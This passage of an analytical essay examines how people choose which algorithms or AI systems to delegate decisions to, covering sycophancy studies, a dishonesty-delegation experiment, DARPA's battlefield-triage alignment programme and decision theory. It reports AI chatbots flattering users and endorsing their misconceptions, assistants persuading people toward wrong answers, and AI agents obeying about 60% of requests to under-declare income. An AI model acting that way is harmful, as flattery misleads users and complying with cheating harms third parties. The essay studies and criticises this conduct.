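| Conclusion and reasons | Go, because being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Conclusion only | Go, because it will strengthen your reputation | 29% |

The most popular advisor argued against the option the participant's values favoured. Perhaps people wanted to hear the best case for the other side from an advisor that shared their values. If so, they weren't choosing the advisor they expected to reach the best decision. The researchers also inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire and didn't ask participants what they would do, so some participants may have agreed with the advice.

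The preference did not last when participants chose advisors for new tasks. The advisor that shared only its reasons lost 12.9 percentage points relative to the one that shared both its conclusion and its reasons. Participants willing to let an advisor act for them split about evenly among the three. The dilemmas had no right answers, so the study can't show which advisor was best. The results suggest that people's preference between advisors is a poor guide to which one they would let act for them.

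### Flattery, confidence and good explanations

People's expectations can be wrong because it is often easier to notice whether an answer is appealing than whether it is right. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo (2025) gave novices one of two chatbots to help with a complex problem. One chatbot endorsed their misconceptions and the other corrected them. Performance improved significantly only with the chatbot that corrected people, but the two groups rated their chatbots equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% did not notice the flattery.

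People sometimes prefer AI that flatters them. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared AI that sided with the user in a personal conflict and AI that did not. Participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again. Those who discussed their own real conflict with it became 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. The version published in *Science* in 2026 adds a third experiment. Such conflicts have no objectively correct answer, so for the hypothetical ones the researchers relied on an online community's verdict that the user was in the wrong. They had no outside verdict for the real ones. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what people like than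 of how much worse the advice was.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. The correct answers were known. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was right on roughly 70% of these questions. Some people saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and accuracy did not change. In an unplanned analysis, people who saw the more persuasive explanations seemed worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

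Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that AI assistants changed people's answers much more often by discussing a question than by stating an answer. Flattery was the tactic most strongly correlated with success, though it may have been more common in conversations that were already going well. People also followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% of the time compared with 65%). An algorithm that can talk may therefore do better in a preference test without making better decisions, as could the agent in Anthropic's trial, whose arguments analysts repeated as their own.

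### When a good choice for the delegator harms others

Even delegators who know which algorithm is best for them may choose one that decides badly for everyone else. In experiments from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants rolled a die ten times and earned one cent for every point reported. The correct report was the number rolled, but a higher one paid more. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it and instructed it in one of three ways.

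| Who reports the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine with a rule for each number rolled | about 75% |
| A machine that learns from example data the participant picks | about 50% |
| A machine with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results were nearly the same. The researchers' explanation is that examples and goals let people profit from cheating without having to ask for it.

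The figure for the dial may overstate cheating. Only one of the dial's seven settings was for full accuracy, so someone who set it at random would count as honest 14% of the time. Some participants may also have chosen a compromise without thinking of it as cheating. These explanations are less plausible for the 20-point fall in honesty among people who had to write a rule for each false report.

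An additional experiment tested delegation preferences more directly by showing participants a series of past reports from several agents and having them pick one to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents, both human and machine, and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. These participants had good information about the agents and used it to pick the one that would earn them the most. The first two premises therefore held, but people still chose the agents that did the task worst, and more accurate information would only have made their choices worse.

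In another version, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross as a tax. On average, they asked human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and AI agents 82.9%, a small but statistically significant difference. The agents differed far more in how often they complied. AI models obeyed about 60% of the requests to declare nothing, while human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating across this experiment and one with dice. Those models are now several generations old, so current AI may refuse more or less often, but people's willingness to ask has probably changed less.

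The participants were anonymous and played for small sums, so a doctor or benefits officer with a reputation to protect might behave better. But delegators' interests often differ from those of the people affected. Köbis and colleagues mention rent-setting software marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued its maker over the software in 2024. Landlords had good reason to prefer the software, which raised the rents their tenants paid.

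### What feedback can correct

Preferences can still be informative, because a delegator who has used two algorithms for months and seen how their decisions turned out may know things that a short test would miss. The best evidence for this also comes from Jones and colleagues. Participants answered 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation and others did not.

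| How often participants followed the assistant | Helpful assistant | Unhelpful assistant |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

People strongly favoured the helpful assistant when they got feedback, but couldn't tell it from the unhelpful one when they didn't. The 10-point difference in favour of the unhelpful assistant without feedback is not reliable. Reliance generally started high and fell when people saw evidence of mistakes, so feedback mainly steered them away from bad assistants. A preference is therefore evidence of quality if people formed it with prompt and honest feedback, but may not be otherwise.

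The feedback in this experiment was unusually easy to learn from, because the assistants were at first either always right or always wrong. Marusich and colleagues also told participants the right answer after every decision, but their AI was right about 70% of the time. Explanations still made people follow it more without making them more accurate. The office's task would be even harder, because its algorithm is right in 84.5% of cases and its staff in 83.5%. The two disagree in 26% of cases, and the office would need about 10,000 cases with known answers to be reasonably sure which was better overall. No member of staff could learn that from experience, although they might well notice the 20-point gap on type B.

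A good record can also mislead people about the next case. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the fifth conversation was about the question the participant had been least sure of, and some assistants with a perfect record argued for the wrong answer. Participants' confidence moved towards that answer by 46 points, close to the 45-point average for assistants with a perfect record.

Feedback outside the laboratory is often late and one-sided. A benefits office hears about wrongful refusals when claimants appeal, but may never hear about wrongful payments. Staff who learn only from appeals will come to prefer an algorithm that approves too many claims. Feedback also can't correct for conflicting interests, since the people who picked dishonest agents knew how those agents would behave.

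### Scoring preference and quality on the same cases

An office can find out how much its staff's preference is worth by checking the cases that staff compared. Take the 200 comparisons in which staff picked the algorithm 170 times. If these are typical cases with yes-or-no decisions, the algorithm and the person reach the same decision in 148 of them. Only the algorithm is right in 27, and only the person is right in 25. Here are two groups of staff who would both report a preference of 85%:

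| | Same decision | Only the algorithm is right | Only the person is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 148 | 27 | 25 | 200 |
| Group 1 picks the algorithm | 126 | 23 | 21 | 170 |
| Group 2 picks the algorithm | 138 | 27 | 5 | 170 |

In 148 comparisons, both decision-makers made the same decision, so these can't show whether staff prefer better decisions. Any preference there must come from something else, such as the wording. For the other 52, the useful measure is how often staff picked the decision-maker that was wrong. Group 1 did so in 25 (48%), about what guessing would produce. It rejected the algorithm in four cases where the algorithm was right and picked it in 21 where it was wrong. Group 2 picked wrongly in only five (10%), even though both groups had the same 85% preference for the algorithm.

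With only 52 comparisons, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The tester can halve it by drawing all 200 comparisons from cases where the two decisions differ. The preference measured on those cases may not hold for the whole caseload, so the office should measure preference separately on ordinary cases. If one decision-maker is nearly always right when the two differ, staff who always pick it will have a low rate of disagreement without judging any case. That would show that they prefer the more accurate decision-maker, but not that they can tell when it is wrong.

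A few additions would show why preference and quality come apart:

- Ask staff which decision they expect to be right, as well as which decision-maker they would pick. If the answers differ, they are choosing for some other reason, such as a wish for control.
- Show the same decision to some staff with a plain explanation and to others with a persuasive one, chosen at random. If the preference changes, the wording caused it.
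- Score each decision by its effect on the claimant as well as by what it costs or saves the staff. If staff reliably pick the decisions that are easiest for them, better feedback won't help.

The office should publish the disagreement rate next to the preference. If the disagreement rate is close to what guessing would produce, as it is for Group 1, the 85% preference is no reason to give the algorithm more cases. The office should then rely on the accuracy figures for type A and type B.

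## Judging delegation where experts disagree

The office could test its staff's preference because someone could later establish the right answer to each case. In battlefield triage, that is often impossible. A medic may have time to treat either one critically wounded soldier or three moderately wounded ones, and equally experienced medics would choose differently.

DARPA designed its In the Moment program for decisions on which trusted experts disagree. It reasons that these decisions have no right answer to score an algorithm against, so trust has to rest on the algorithm's similarity to a trusted person. On this view, a medic who would trust a certain surgeon with a decision should also be able to trust an algorithm that shares the surgeon's decision-making attributes.

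DARPA also has a practical reason for wanting adjustable algorithms. A commander's orders can change during a mission, so the military needs to be able to change an algorithm's priorities without rebuilding it. By contrast, a carmaker can set a self-driving car's risk tolerance in advance because the rules of the road rarely change.

Experts can disagree because they have different aims or because they expect different results, so their disagreement does not by itself show that there is no right answer. Two medics who both want to save as many lives as possible may still disagree about which patient will survive. At least one of them is then mistaken, and records of similar injuries might show which. Accuracy is undefined only where the disagreement is about aims.

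### From a medic's answers to an alignment score

DARPA says the attributes could include how a person assesses a situation or responds to time pressure, but most of those tested concern values. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of one team in the programme, which concentrated on two attributes. "Volume of life" is how strongly a medic prioritises saving the most people. "Quality of life" is how strongly a medic favours patients who are likely to function well afterwards.

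To measure volume of life, the team showed medics a series of short scenarios, each with two casualties, and had them pick one of five courses of action. The team turned each medic's answers into a probability distribution rather than an average, because a medic who always takes a middle course has the same average as one who alternates between extremes. An accurate profile needs an estimated 30 to 50 answers per scenario. The experiments used far fewer, so the team smoothed the answers into a continuous curve.

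The alignment score compares the medic's distribution with the algorithm's. Cohn and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions, P and Q, lie from their average, M:

divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ M)

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap, so a lower divergence means closer alignment. Suppose for simplicity that each scenario has only two options, one of which saves more lives:

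| Medic picks the option that saves more lives | Algorithm picks it | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 80% | 0 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 |

Even the first row doesn't guarantee that the medic and the algorithm make the same decisions. If each picks the option that saves more lives in eight of ten scenarios, and their exceptions don't overlap, they disagree in four of the ten despite a perfect score. DARPA asked for algorithms that show the same attributes as the trusted person in the same contexts, but comparing overall patterns can't confirm that.

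### Tuning an algorithm to the score

One of the algorithms that the programme developed searches a library of earlier triage decisions for cases that resemble the current one medically and that fit the required attributes. Another approach uses a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, explain how to tune one without retraining it. They wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", which means favouring patients who have behaved well. To make the model score high on fairness, for example, the software does the following:

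1. It gives the model a description of a very fair decision-maker and asks for a decision five times. (The answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random.)
2. It gives the model a description of an unfair decision-maker and asks another five times.
3. It adds a point to an option for each choice under the fair description and subtracts a point for each choice under the unfair one.
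4. It picks the option with the most points.

If the model picks patient A four times and patient B once when given the fair description, and A twice and B three times when given the unfair one, A gets 4 − 2 = 2 points and B gets 1 − 3 = −2, so the algorithm treats A. Before tuning, the best model picked the option that matched the desired attribute about half the time. After tuning, this rose to 83% when the target was a high level of the attribute and 86% when it was a low level. The scenario writers had decided which option went with which attribute, so these figures measure how well the model followed its instructions rather than the quality of its choices.

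The models in that experiment are now long out of date, but newer ones don't always follow such instructions fully either. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) tested current model families on emergency triage. Telling Claude models how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms always moved their decisions in the right direction, but generally not far enough. The paper also found that models have default priorities when nobody specifies any, and that clinicians could not easily predict them. The programme therefore can't assume that its baseline algorithm is neutral because nobody has tuned it.

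### What the experiments found

In Cohn and colleagues' first structured test, alignment did not significantly predict trust. The 32 participants, who were military and civilian medical workers, rated decision-makers without knowing which were algorithms. The team then made the scenarios clearer, partly by adding a standard score for the severity of each patient's injuries. In the next study, alignment predicted trust and willingness to delegate for volume of life but not for quality of life.

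The team then changed how it scored the attributes, using answers from a separate group of people to calibrate the scores, and reanalysed the same study. Alignment now predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The new scoring may well be better, but revising a score after seeing the results makes it more likely to predict trust by chance, so the finding needs confirmation with new participants.

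The programme's evaluation team reports stronger results in a set of slides, McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. The 64 participants came from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, and most of the people recruited were combat medics. The researchers measured four attributes:

- merit focus, or how far a person prioritises patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation
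- affiliation focus, or how far a person prioritises patients with closer ties to their own military unit
- personal safety, or how far a person puts their own safety first when in danger
- search or stay, or how far a person prioritises looking for more casualties over treating those already found.

Each participant then saw decisions by an algorithm tuned to priorities close to their own, one tuned to very different priorities, and the baseline. They picked the aligned algorithm over the baseline in 85% of forced choices. With about four observations per person, the margin of error is at most about nine percentage points, so the result is far above 50%. Each one-unit increase in alignment multiplied the odds of picking the aligned algorithm by 2.75, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%.

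Alignment predicted trust ratings much more weakly. The correlation was 0.22 when the algorithms matched participants on one attribute and 0.23 when they matched on several, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. This is compatible with the 85%, because someone forced to choose between two algorithms may pick the one they trust slightly more every time.

The undated slides don't name a phase of the programme, but they probably report second-phase data from 2025 or later. The algorithms imitated individuals and search or stay concerns mass-casualty events, as DARPA had planned for the second phase. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* says that this phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity, which the slides still list as a possible future direction. However, Cohn and colleagues had already compared algorithms with individuals in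 their earlier tests, so the data could be from the end of the first phase. Citing the 85% as proof that the programme met its second-phase target would be premature.

More importantly, the experiment tested whether medics prefer an algorithm that resembles themselves, whereas DARPA's first example was an algorithm modelled on highly experienced professionals for soldiers with little medical training. A medic who picks the algorithm that resembles them shows that they prefer their own priorities, and an inexperienced medic may do so as readily as an expert.

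The journal paper *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) reports the same relationship, and a pilot study with civilians suggests that it doesn't depend on expertise. For that study, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) recruited 263 people with no medical training through Reddit and an online task marketplace. Participants made triage decisions and then rated their trust in a decision-maker that had made the same or the opposite choice in a similar scenario. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the decision-maker had made the same choice (p = 0.02). Since participants weren't trained to judge medical quality, they were basing their trust on whether the decision-maker agreed with them.

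Smith and colleagues also varied whether participants saw explanations for the decisions. The estimated effect of explanations was larger among people who disagreed with the decision-maker than among those who already agreed, but the difference could easily be due to chance. These figures don't support their conclusion that explanations had the greatest effect on people who already agreed.

The UK has also run trials. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes two held in October 2025, in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Researchers measured participants' merit focus, affiliation focus, and preferences about the quality and quantity of life, first on a computer and then in virtual reality. Participants then reviewed the decisions of a "medic" whose priorities were either similar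 to or different from their own, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Dstl's account gives no results, and UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported that analysis was continuing.

As with DARPA's blinded comparison, we can't tell from these answers how many people would refuse a decision-maker they knew was an AI. Comparing aligned decision-makers with misaligned ones is also an easier test than comparing them with a baseline, because the misaligned ones differ from the participant by design.

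### When people share a bias

Two of the attributes conflict with the law of war. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which the wounded are treated. A medic with a high affiliation focus gives priority to members of their own unit. A medic with a high merit focus might, in Dstl's example, treat the victim of an attack before the injured attacker. An algorithm that copied either priority would break the rule in every unit that used it.

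Affiliation focus is hard to defend under the Convention's wording, even though Dstl describes it as a choice between patients with comparable injuries. If only urgent medical reasons can justify priority, a shared uniform can't. A defender might say that the medic needs some other reason to break a tie, but the medic could treat whoever is nearest or draw lots.

Experts can prefer an algorithm because it shares their bias. Suppose the office has 40 emergency grants to award on top of its 1,000 cases. Two equally needy families apply for each grant, one local and one from elsewhere, and the rules forbid staff to consider where a family comes from. Staff still give 36 of the 40 grants to the local family. An algorithm tuned to their past decisions does the same, while a baseline algorithm gives local families 20. The tuned algorithm would get an excellent alignment score, and staff would probably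 prefer it, because it favors local families as often as they do.

A question with no single right answer usually still has many wrong ones. Medics may disagree about which of two critically injured patients to treat first, yet all agree that a patient with a sprained wrist can wait. An algorithm that puts the patient with the sprained wrist first has made a clear mistake. Alignment tests can easily miss such mistakes because their scenarios mostly offer options that a reasonable person might choose.

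The programme's evidence is also partly circular, because DARPA asked researchers to design the alignment score to correlate with human trust, and Cohn and colleagues revised their scoring after the first version failed to predict trust well. A correlation between the two shows that the researchers have learned to predict what people will trust, which is useful, but neither measure is linked to what happens to the patients.

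Most published criticism concerns battlefield AI in general rather than this programme. The philosopher Shannon French, in *War and Technology*, argues that the kinds of mistakes an AI makes matter as well as the number. A triage system that made fewer mistakes than human medics but consistently underestimated one race's chances of survival would be unethical to use. The same objection applies to an alignment score, which doesn't show which patients a priority harms. French's doubts about what AI can do are out of date, but this argument doesn't depend on them.

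French also discusses moral injury, the psychological harm people can suffer when they act against their values or witness others doing so. Drawing on work by Sara Gaines, French doubts that handing triage to an AI would protect medics, because they would remain at risk unless they fully agreed with its decisions. This is a point in favour of alignment, since a medic may find it easier to live with a decision they would have made themselves, even if their agreement is not evidence that the decision is good.

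More broadly, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) argue in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* that calling work "basic research" lets academics avoid moral questions about its military use. Dstl likewise calls In the Moment a "fundamental research program", although DARPA's announcement mentions eventually fielding such algorithms. The label is accurate for the present work, but it does not justify postponing the legal questions, because researchers are choosing now which attributes to build in.

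### What the programme's defenders can reply

One reply is that measuring an attribute doesn't mean endorsing it. DARPA's plan includes a separate team to advise on law, ethics and military policy and to draft a model for certifying triage algorithms. Measurement also lets developers remove a bias, for example by setting an algorithm's affiliation focus to zero, which is harder to do with a medic.

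This reply is sound, but it creates a problem for the programme's own argument. If a medic favours their own unit, an algorithm that doesn't will resemble the medic less, so its alignment score will fall and the medic may be less willing to delegate to it. The developer must accept a lower score to obey the law, so the score can't be the final standard.

Defenders can also point out that the military already trusts the reference experts with critical decisions. Vetting should keep out incompetent and reckless people, but it is less likely to catch a bias that the vetters share. The pool is also small, and DARPA's first-phase goal was to match the largest cluster within it, which could be two people in a pool of five. Vetting is irrelevant to the 85%, because the algorithms in that experiment matched the participants.

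The best reply is that developers can test competence separately. McVay and colleagues describe the aim as "AI beyond competence", which suggests that an algorithm should be shown to be competent before anyone asks whether it is aligned. An algorithm that treats the sprained wrist first would then fail before medics could express a preference for it. But a test of medical competence won't catch an algorithm that always favours its own side among equally urgent patients. That requires a separate test of whether the algorithm follows the rules.

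### Weighing values against accuracy and reach

This doesn't establish how similar an algorithm's priorities have to be to the delegator's. People often delegate to someone whose aims differ from theirs, such as a financial adviser who charges higher fees than they would like, because the adviser knows more. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off mathematically, using how closely the agent's values match the delegator's, how accurate its beliefs are, and what it is able to do (its "reach"). An alignment score based on medics' priorities measures only how closely the values match.

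Universal delegation means being willing to hand over any decision at all, and its conditions are severe. Even if the two have identical values, the delegator must have what the paper calls total trust:

delegator's expectation of X, on learning that the agent expects at least t, ≥ t

This must hold for every quantity X and every number t. For example, a medic who learns that the algorithm expects a plan to save at least 12 people must then also expect it to save at least 12.

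If their values may differ, the delegator must also end up agreeing with the agent's choices. Suppose the medic learns exactly what the algorithm believes and values, and now prefers one course of action to another. The algorithm must have the same preference, for every such pair. Roughly speaking, a single exception is enough to rule out universal delegation, because someone could face a decision between just those two options and would do better to keep it. (The proof assumes a rich enough range of possible decisions.)

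Limited delegation is much easier to justify, because the delegator needs to come out ahead only on the decisions in question. Herrmann and colleagues describe a forecaster who always gives a 60% chance of rain when it is going to rain and a 40% chance when it isn't. Someone who thinks the chances are even should let this forecaster decide any bet on rain, since delegating will never do worse on average than deciding alone and will often do better. Yet that person doesn't have total trust in the forecaster. If the forecaster says 60%, someone who knows about the habit would pay 90p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, while the forecaster would refuse.

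In the office, delegating the 700 type A cases adds 70 right answers. Suppose the algorithm also gives hardship less weight than the office wants, and this does as much harm on those cases as 30 wrong answers. Delegating type A still gains the equivalent of 40 right answers. Delegating type B as well would lose 60, which makes delegating everything a net loss of 20 even before counting the harm from the algorithm's different priorities on type B. The same degree of misalignment can therefore be acceptable for one group of cases and unacceptable for the whole caseload.

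The range of options a decision-maker can reach can matter as much as its accuracy. In another of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob have the same knowledge and aims, and they open boxes containing gains or losses. Alice can open three boxes, worth an average of 0.67 to her if she leaves the bad one shut. Bob can also open two more, both good, which raises the average to 1.9. Alice should let Bob choose even if he keeps 1 from each box as a fee. But if the extra boxes instead held large losses for Alice that Bob didn't mind, his wider reach would be a reason not to delegate.

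Herrmann and colleagues also propose a score for such comparisons, but as they define it, the score counts gains twice, because it rewards a gain and also penalises missing one. Accepting a bet with an even chance of winning 3 or losing 5 therefore scores better than refusing it, although accepting loses 1 on average. Comparing average payoffs is safer. The theorems about universal delegation don't depend on the score.

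The analysis supports a narrower use of triage algorithms than DARPA's talk of taking people off the loop might suggest. An algorithm that can identify which injuries kill fastest could be a good choice for deciding who gets a tourniquet first when the soldier has little training, even if it weighs quality of life a little differently than the soldier would. The same algorithm could be a bad choice for deciding whether to evacuate wounded prisoners, because medical knowledge helps less with that decision and differences in values matter more.

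The theory provides no way to decide whose values should count. It evaluates every decision by the delegator's own aims, which implies that a medic who favours their own unit is right to choose an algorithm that does the same. It also assumes that the person and the agent both have consistent preferences, which many AI systems don't. The paper argues in response that if universal delegation is hard to justify for ideal agents, it will be harder to justify for real ones.

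### Tests that don't need a single right answer

Experts who disagree about the best decision may still agree about the bad ones. A tester can ask a panel to mark every option in a scenario as acceptable or unacceptable, and count how often the algorithm picks one that nearly everyone rejects. The panel shouldn't include the people whose attributes the algorithm copies, and it should include someone who knows the law. Serious mistakes may be rare, so the test has to cover many decisions. If the panel finds no unacceptable decision among 300, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%.

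To find a bias, the tester can change a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the decision changes. The office could show its algorithm each pair of families twice, with their home towns swapped the second time. The algorithm should choose the same family both times. If it favours the local family in 36 of the 40 pairs both times, its choice will change in at least 32 of them. A triage algorithm would need the same test for patients' uniforms and for which patient started the fight.

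Simulated outcomes can show how much of a disagreement is really about values. Suppose two algorithms each handle a simulated bombing with 20 casualties:

| | Survivors | Survivors who recover fully |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm X | 15 | 9 |
| Algorithm Y | 13 | 8 |
| Algorithm Y after changes | 13 | 11 |

X is better than the original Y on both outcomes, so choosing between them doesn't require deciding how much a full recovery is worth. The choice between X and the changed Y does depend on that, so it makes sense to ask which of those two algorithms matches a trusted surgeon's priorities. The tester should keep the outcomes separate, because adding them up would hide a judgement about how much each is worth. The results are also only as reliable as the simulation's assumptions about who survives which injuries.

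A tester can measure an algorithm's priorities separately from its medical knowledge, as *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* does by comparing each model's decisions with its own probability estimates. Suppose a model treats a patient as an emergency whenever it estimates at least a 10% chance of one. At 10%, treating the patient as an emergency has a 90% chance of being a false alarm, while not doing so has a 10% chance of missing an emergency. Its threshold therefore implies that a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital can then decide whether it agrees with that ratio and, separately, check whether the model's 10% estimates are accurate.

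The people affected by the decisions should also have a say. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, written for a British project on battlefield triage, considers casualties, commanders and affected civilians as well as the medics who would operate the drone. The In the Moment delegation experiments included only the people who would hand over the decision. Researchers could describe an algorithm's priorities to soldiers and civilians and ask whether they would accept those priorities if they didn't know which casualty they would be or which side they would be on. Even a large majority couldn't override the Geneva Convention. But if people accept the priorities when they imagine belonging to the medic's unit and reject them when they imagine being outsiders, that is a strong reason to keep those decisions with a person who must answer for them.

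## Setting targets for successive phases of development

DARPA set numerical targets for its In the Moment programme before any team had built an algorithm. In the first phase, triage professionals would have to prefer the aligned algorithm to the baseline in 60% of choices. The 2022 announcement contains two figures for the second phase, 85% in its table of targets and 80% in the text below. The programme seems to have kept the higher figure, since Kitware later gave the goal as 85%. DARPA called all its targets preliminary and let the evaluation team propose changes.

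DARPA set two other targets alongside the one for medics' preference for the aligned algorithm. The first was for the correlation between the alignment score and people's ratings of trust, which had to reach 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second. DARPA chose these values because trust researchers generally regard 0.25 to 0.4 as a medium correlation and anything above 0.4 as strong. The second was for the algorithm to match the largest cluster of trusted people, and later a single person. If medics did not prefer the aligned algorithm, evaluators could use these targets to check whether the score had missed what medics care about or the algorithm had failed to match the people it was aligned to.

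McVay and colleagues report correlations of 0.22 and 0.23, which are below even the first-phase target. The comparison is rough because DARPA specified an intraclass correlation and the slides appear to give an ordinary one. But the intraclass correlations would probably have been no higher, since they also fall when two measures differ in level or spread. The same experiments produced the 85% preference, so a programme can reach its most ambitious preference target with an alignment score that predicts trust only weakly.

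### From nurses' accuracy to medics' preferences

DARPA explains the preference targets only in a footnote, which cites three papers on the performance of triage nurses as the motivation. The broadest, *A review of triage accuracy and future direction* (Tam, Chung and Lou, 2018), covers nine studies of how well emergency nurses sort patients by urgency. In studies of several hospitals, nurses were right about 60% of the time. The best result from a single hospital was 82.9%. DARPA doesn't explain how it derived the targets from this research, but judging by these figures, it seems to have taken typical human performance as the first goal and something close to the best as the second.

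That would be a sensible way to set a target for accuracy, but a figure for accuracy can't justify a figure for preference. In the review, accuracy is how often a nurse gives a patient the same level of urgency as an expert does, which assumes that the expert is right. DARPA started In the Moment because experts disagree. The percentages expected from guessing also differ. Several of the studies used a five-level scale, on which a nurse who guessed would be right about 20% of the time, so 60% shows considerable skill. In a choice between two algorithms, guessing would give 50%, so 60% is only ten points higher.

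Medics are imperfect judges of triage decisions, so even an excellent algorithm won't win every comparison. DARPA may have reasoned this way, but this reasoning leads to different targets. Someone who recognises the better of two decisions 60% of the time and otherwise guesses will pick it 60% + 20% = 80% of the time. Someone who recognises it 82.9% of the time would pick it about 91% of the time.

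The review also gives a reason for caution about judging an algorithm by how closely it matches people. In two of the studies, nurses agreed with one another more than with the experts (78% against 59.6%, and 73% against 59.2%). Tam and colleagues infer that the nurses shared misunderstandings, perhaps picked up from their instructors, although the two kinds of figure may not be strictly comparable. If the inference is right, an algorithm could match these nurses closely, and win their approval, by making the same mistakes.

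### The case for rising targets

A research funder has good reason to raise its targets from one phase to the next. An early phase tests whether an idea works at all, which a small effect is enough to show, while a later phase tests whether the result is nearly ready for use. Setting the targets in advance also makes it harder for a team to call any result a success, and gives the funder a natural point to stop. DARPA planned to finish the first-phase evaluation by month 19 and decide at about month 21 which teams would continue. It also barred any contractor from doing both the development and the evaluation of the technology.

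A target of 60% is reasonable as a test of feasibility, because any reliable preference above 50% shows that the attributes matter to people. The second target, 85%, is much more demanding than the 25-point increase suggests. If medics either recognise the aligned algorithm as closer to their own priorities or guess at random, a 60% preference means that they recognise it in 20% of choices. They would have to recognise it in 60% of choices to reach an 80% preference, and in 70% to reach 85%.

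Rising targets measure progress only if the phases are otherwise alike, and DARPA planned to change two other things. Algorithms would have to match one person instead of a group, and the cases would get harder. DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) describes the move to mass-casualty triage as an increase in the complexity of the decisions. According to Kitware, the second phase, which by then was about cybersecurity, also required algorithms to balance several attributes that may conflict. An increase from 60% to 85% would therefore not show how much the algorithms had improved. To measure the improvement, evaluators could run the later algorithms on first-phase scenarios that the developers had never seen.

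### Better algorithms and harder cases

In the office with 1,000 cases, improving the algorithm only sometimes raises the best delegation rate, although people who plan these rates often assume that it should. The algorithm is right on 95% of type A cases and 60% of type B, while staff are right on 85% and 80%. The best rate is therefore 70%, which means delegating only the type A cases.

Suppose developers raise the algorithm's accuracy on type B from 60% to 75%. Its overall accuracy rises from 84.5% to 89%, but staff are still better at type B, so the best share to delegate stays at 70% and the office still gets 905 cases right. If accuracy on type B instead reaches 85%, the algorithm is better than staff at every type of case, so the best share rises to 100% and the office gets 920 right.

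The improvement to 75% has some value. If a right decision is worth £100, using staff on type B cases used to be worthwhile when their time cost less than £20 a case. The limit is now £5, so an office whose staff cost more than that might already delegate every case to the algorithm.

Now suppose that the next phase has 300 type A cases and 700 type B, and that the algorithm and the staff perform as well as before. The best delegation rate falls to 30%. The table shows what would happen in each situation if a manager insisted on a rate of 85%, assuming staff chose the best possible cases to hand over.

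| Situation | Best share | Right answers at the best share | Right answers at a rate of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original office | 70% | 905 | 875 |
| Algorithm 75% right on type B | 70% | 905 | 897.5 |
| Algorithm 85% right on type B | 100% | 920 | 912.5 |
| Original algorithm, 700 type B cases | 30% | 845 | 735 |

A delegation rate of 85% is wrong in every row, and in the third row it is too low. In the last row, staff working alone would get 815 cases right, so an office that met the 85% target would do worse than one with no algorithm.

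A manager who used DARPA's figures as delegation rates could easily end up in the last row, with a higher target for harder cases. DARPA's target doesn't have this flaw because it applies to a preference between two algorithms.

### When the rate becomes the goal

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how Marilyn Strathern later generalised this into the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper applies the rule to AI benchmarks, which lose their meaning when developers tune a system towards the preferences of the people who rate it. A delegation test can lose its meaning in the same way if developers build an algorithm to win it.

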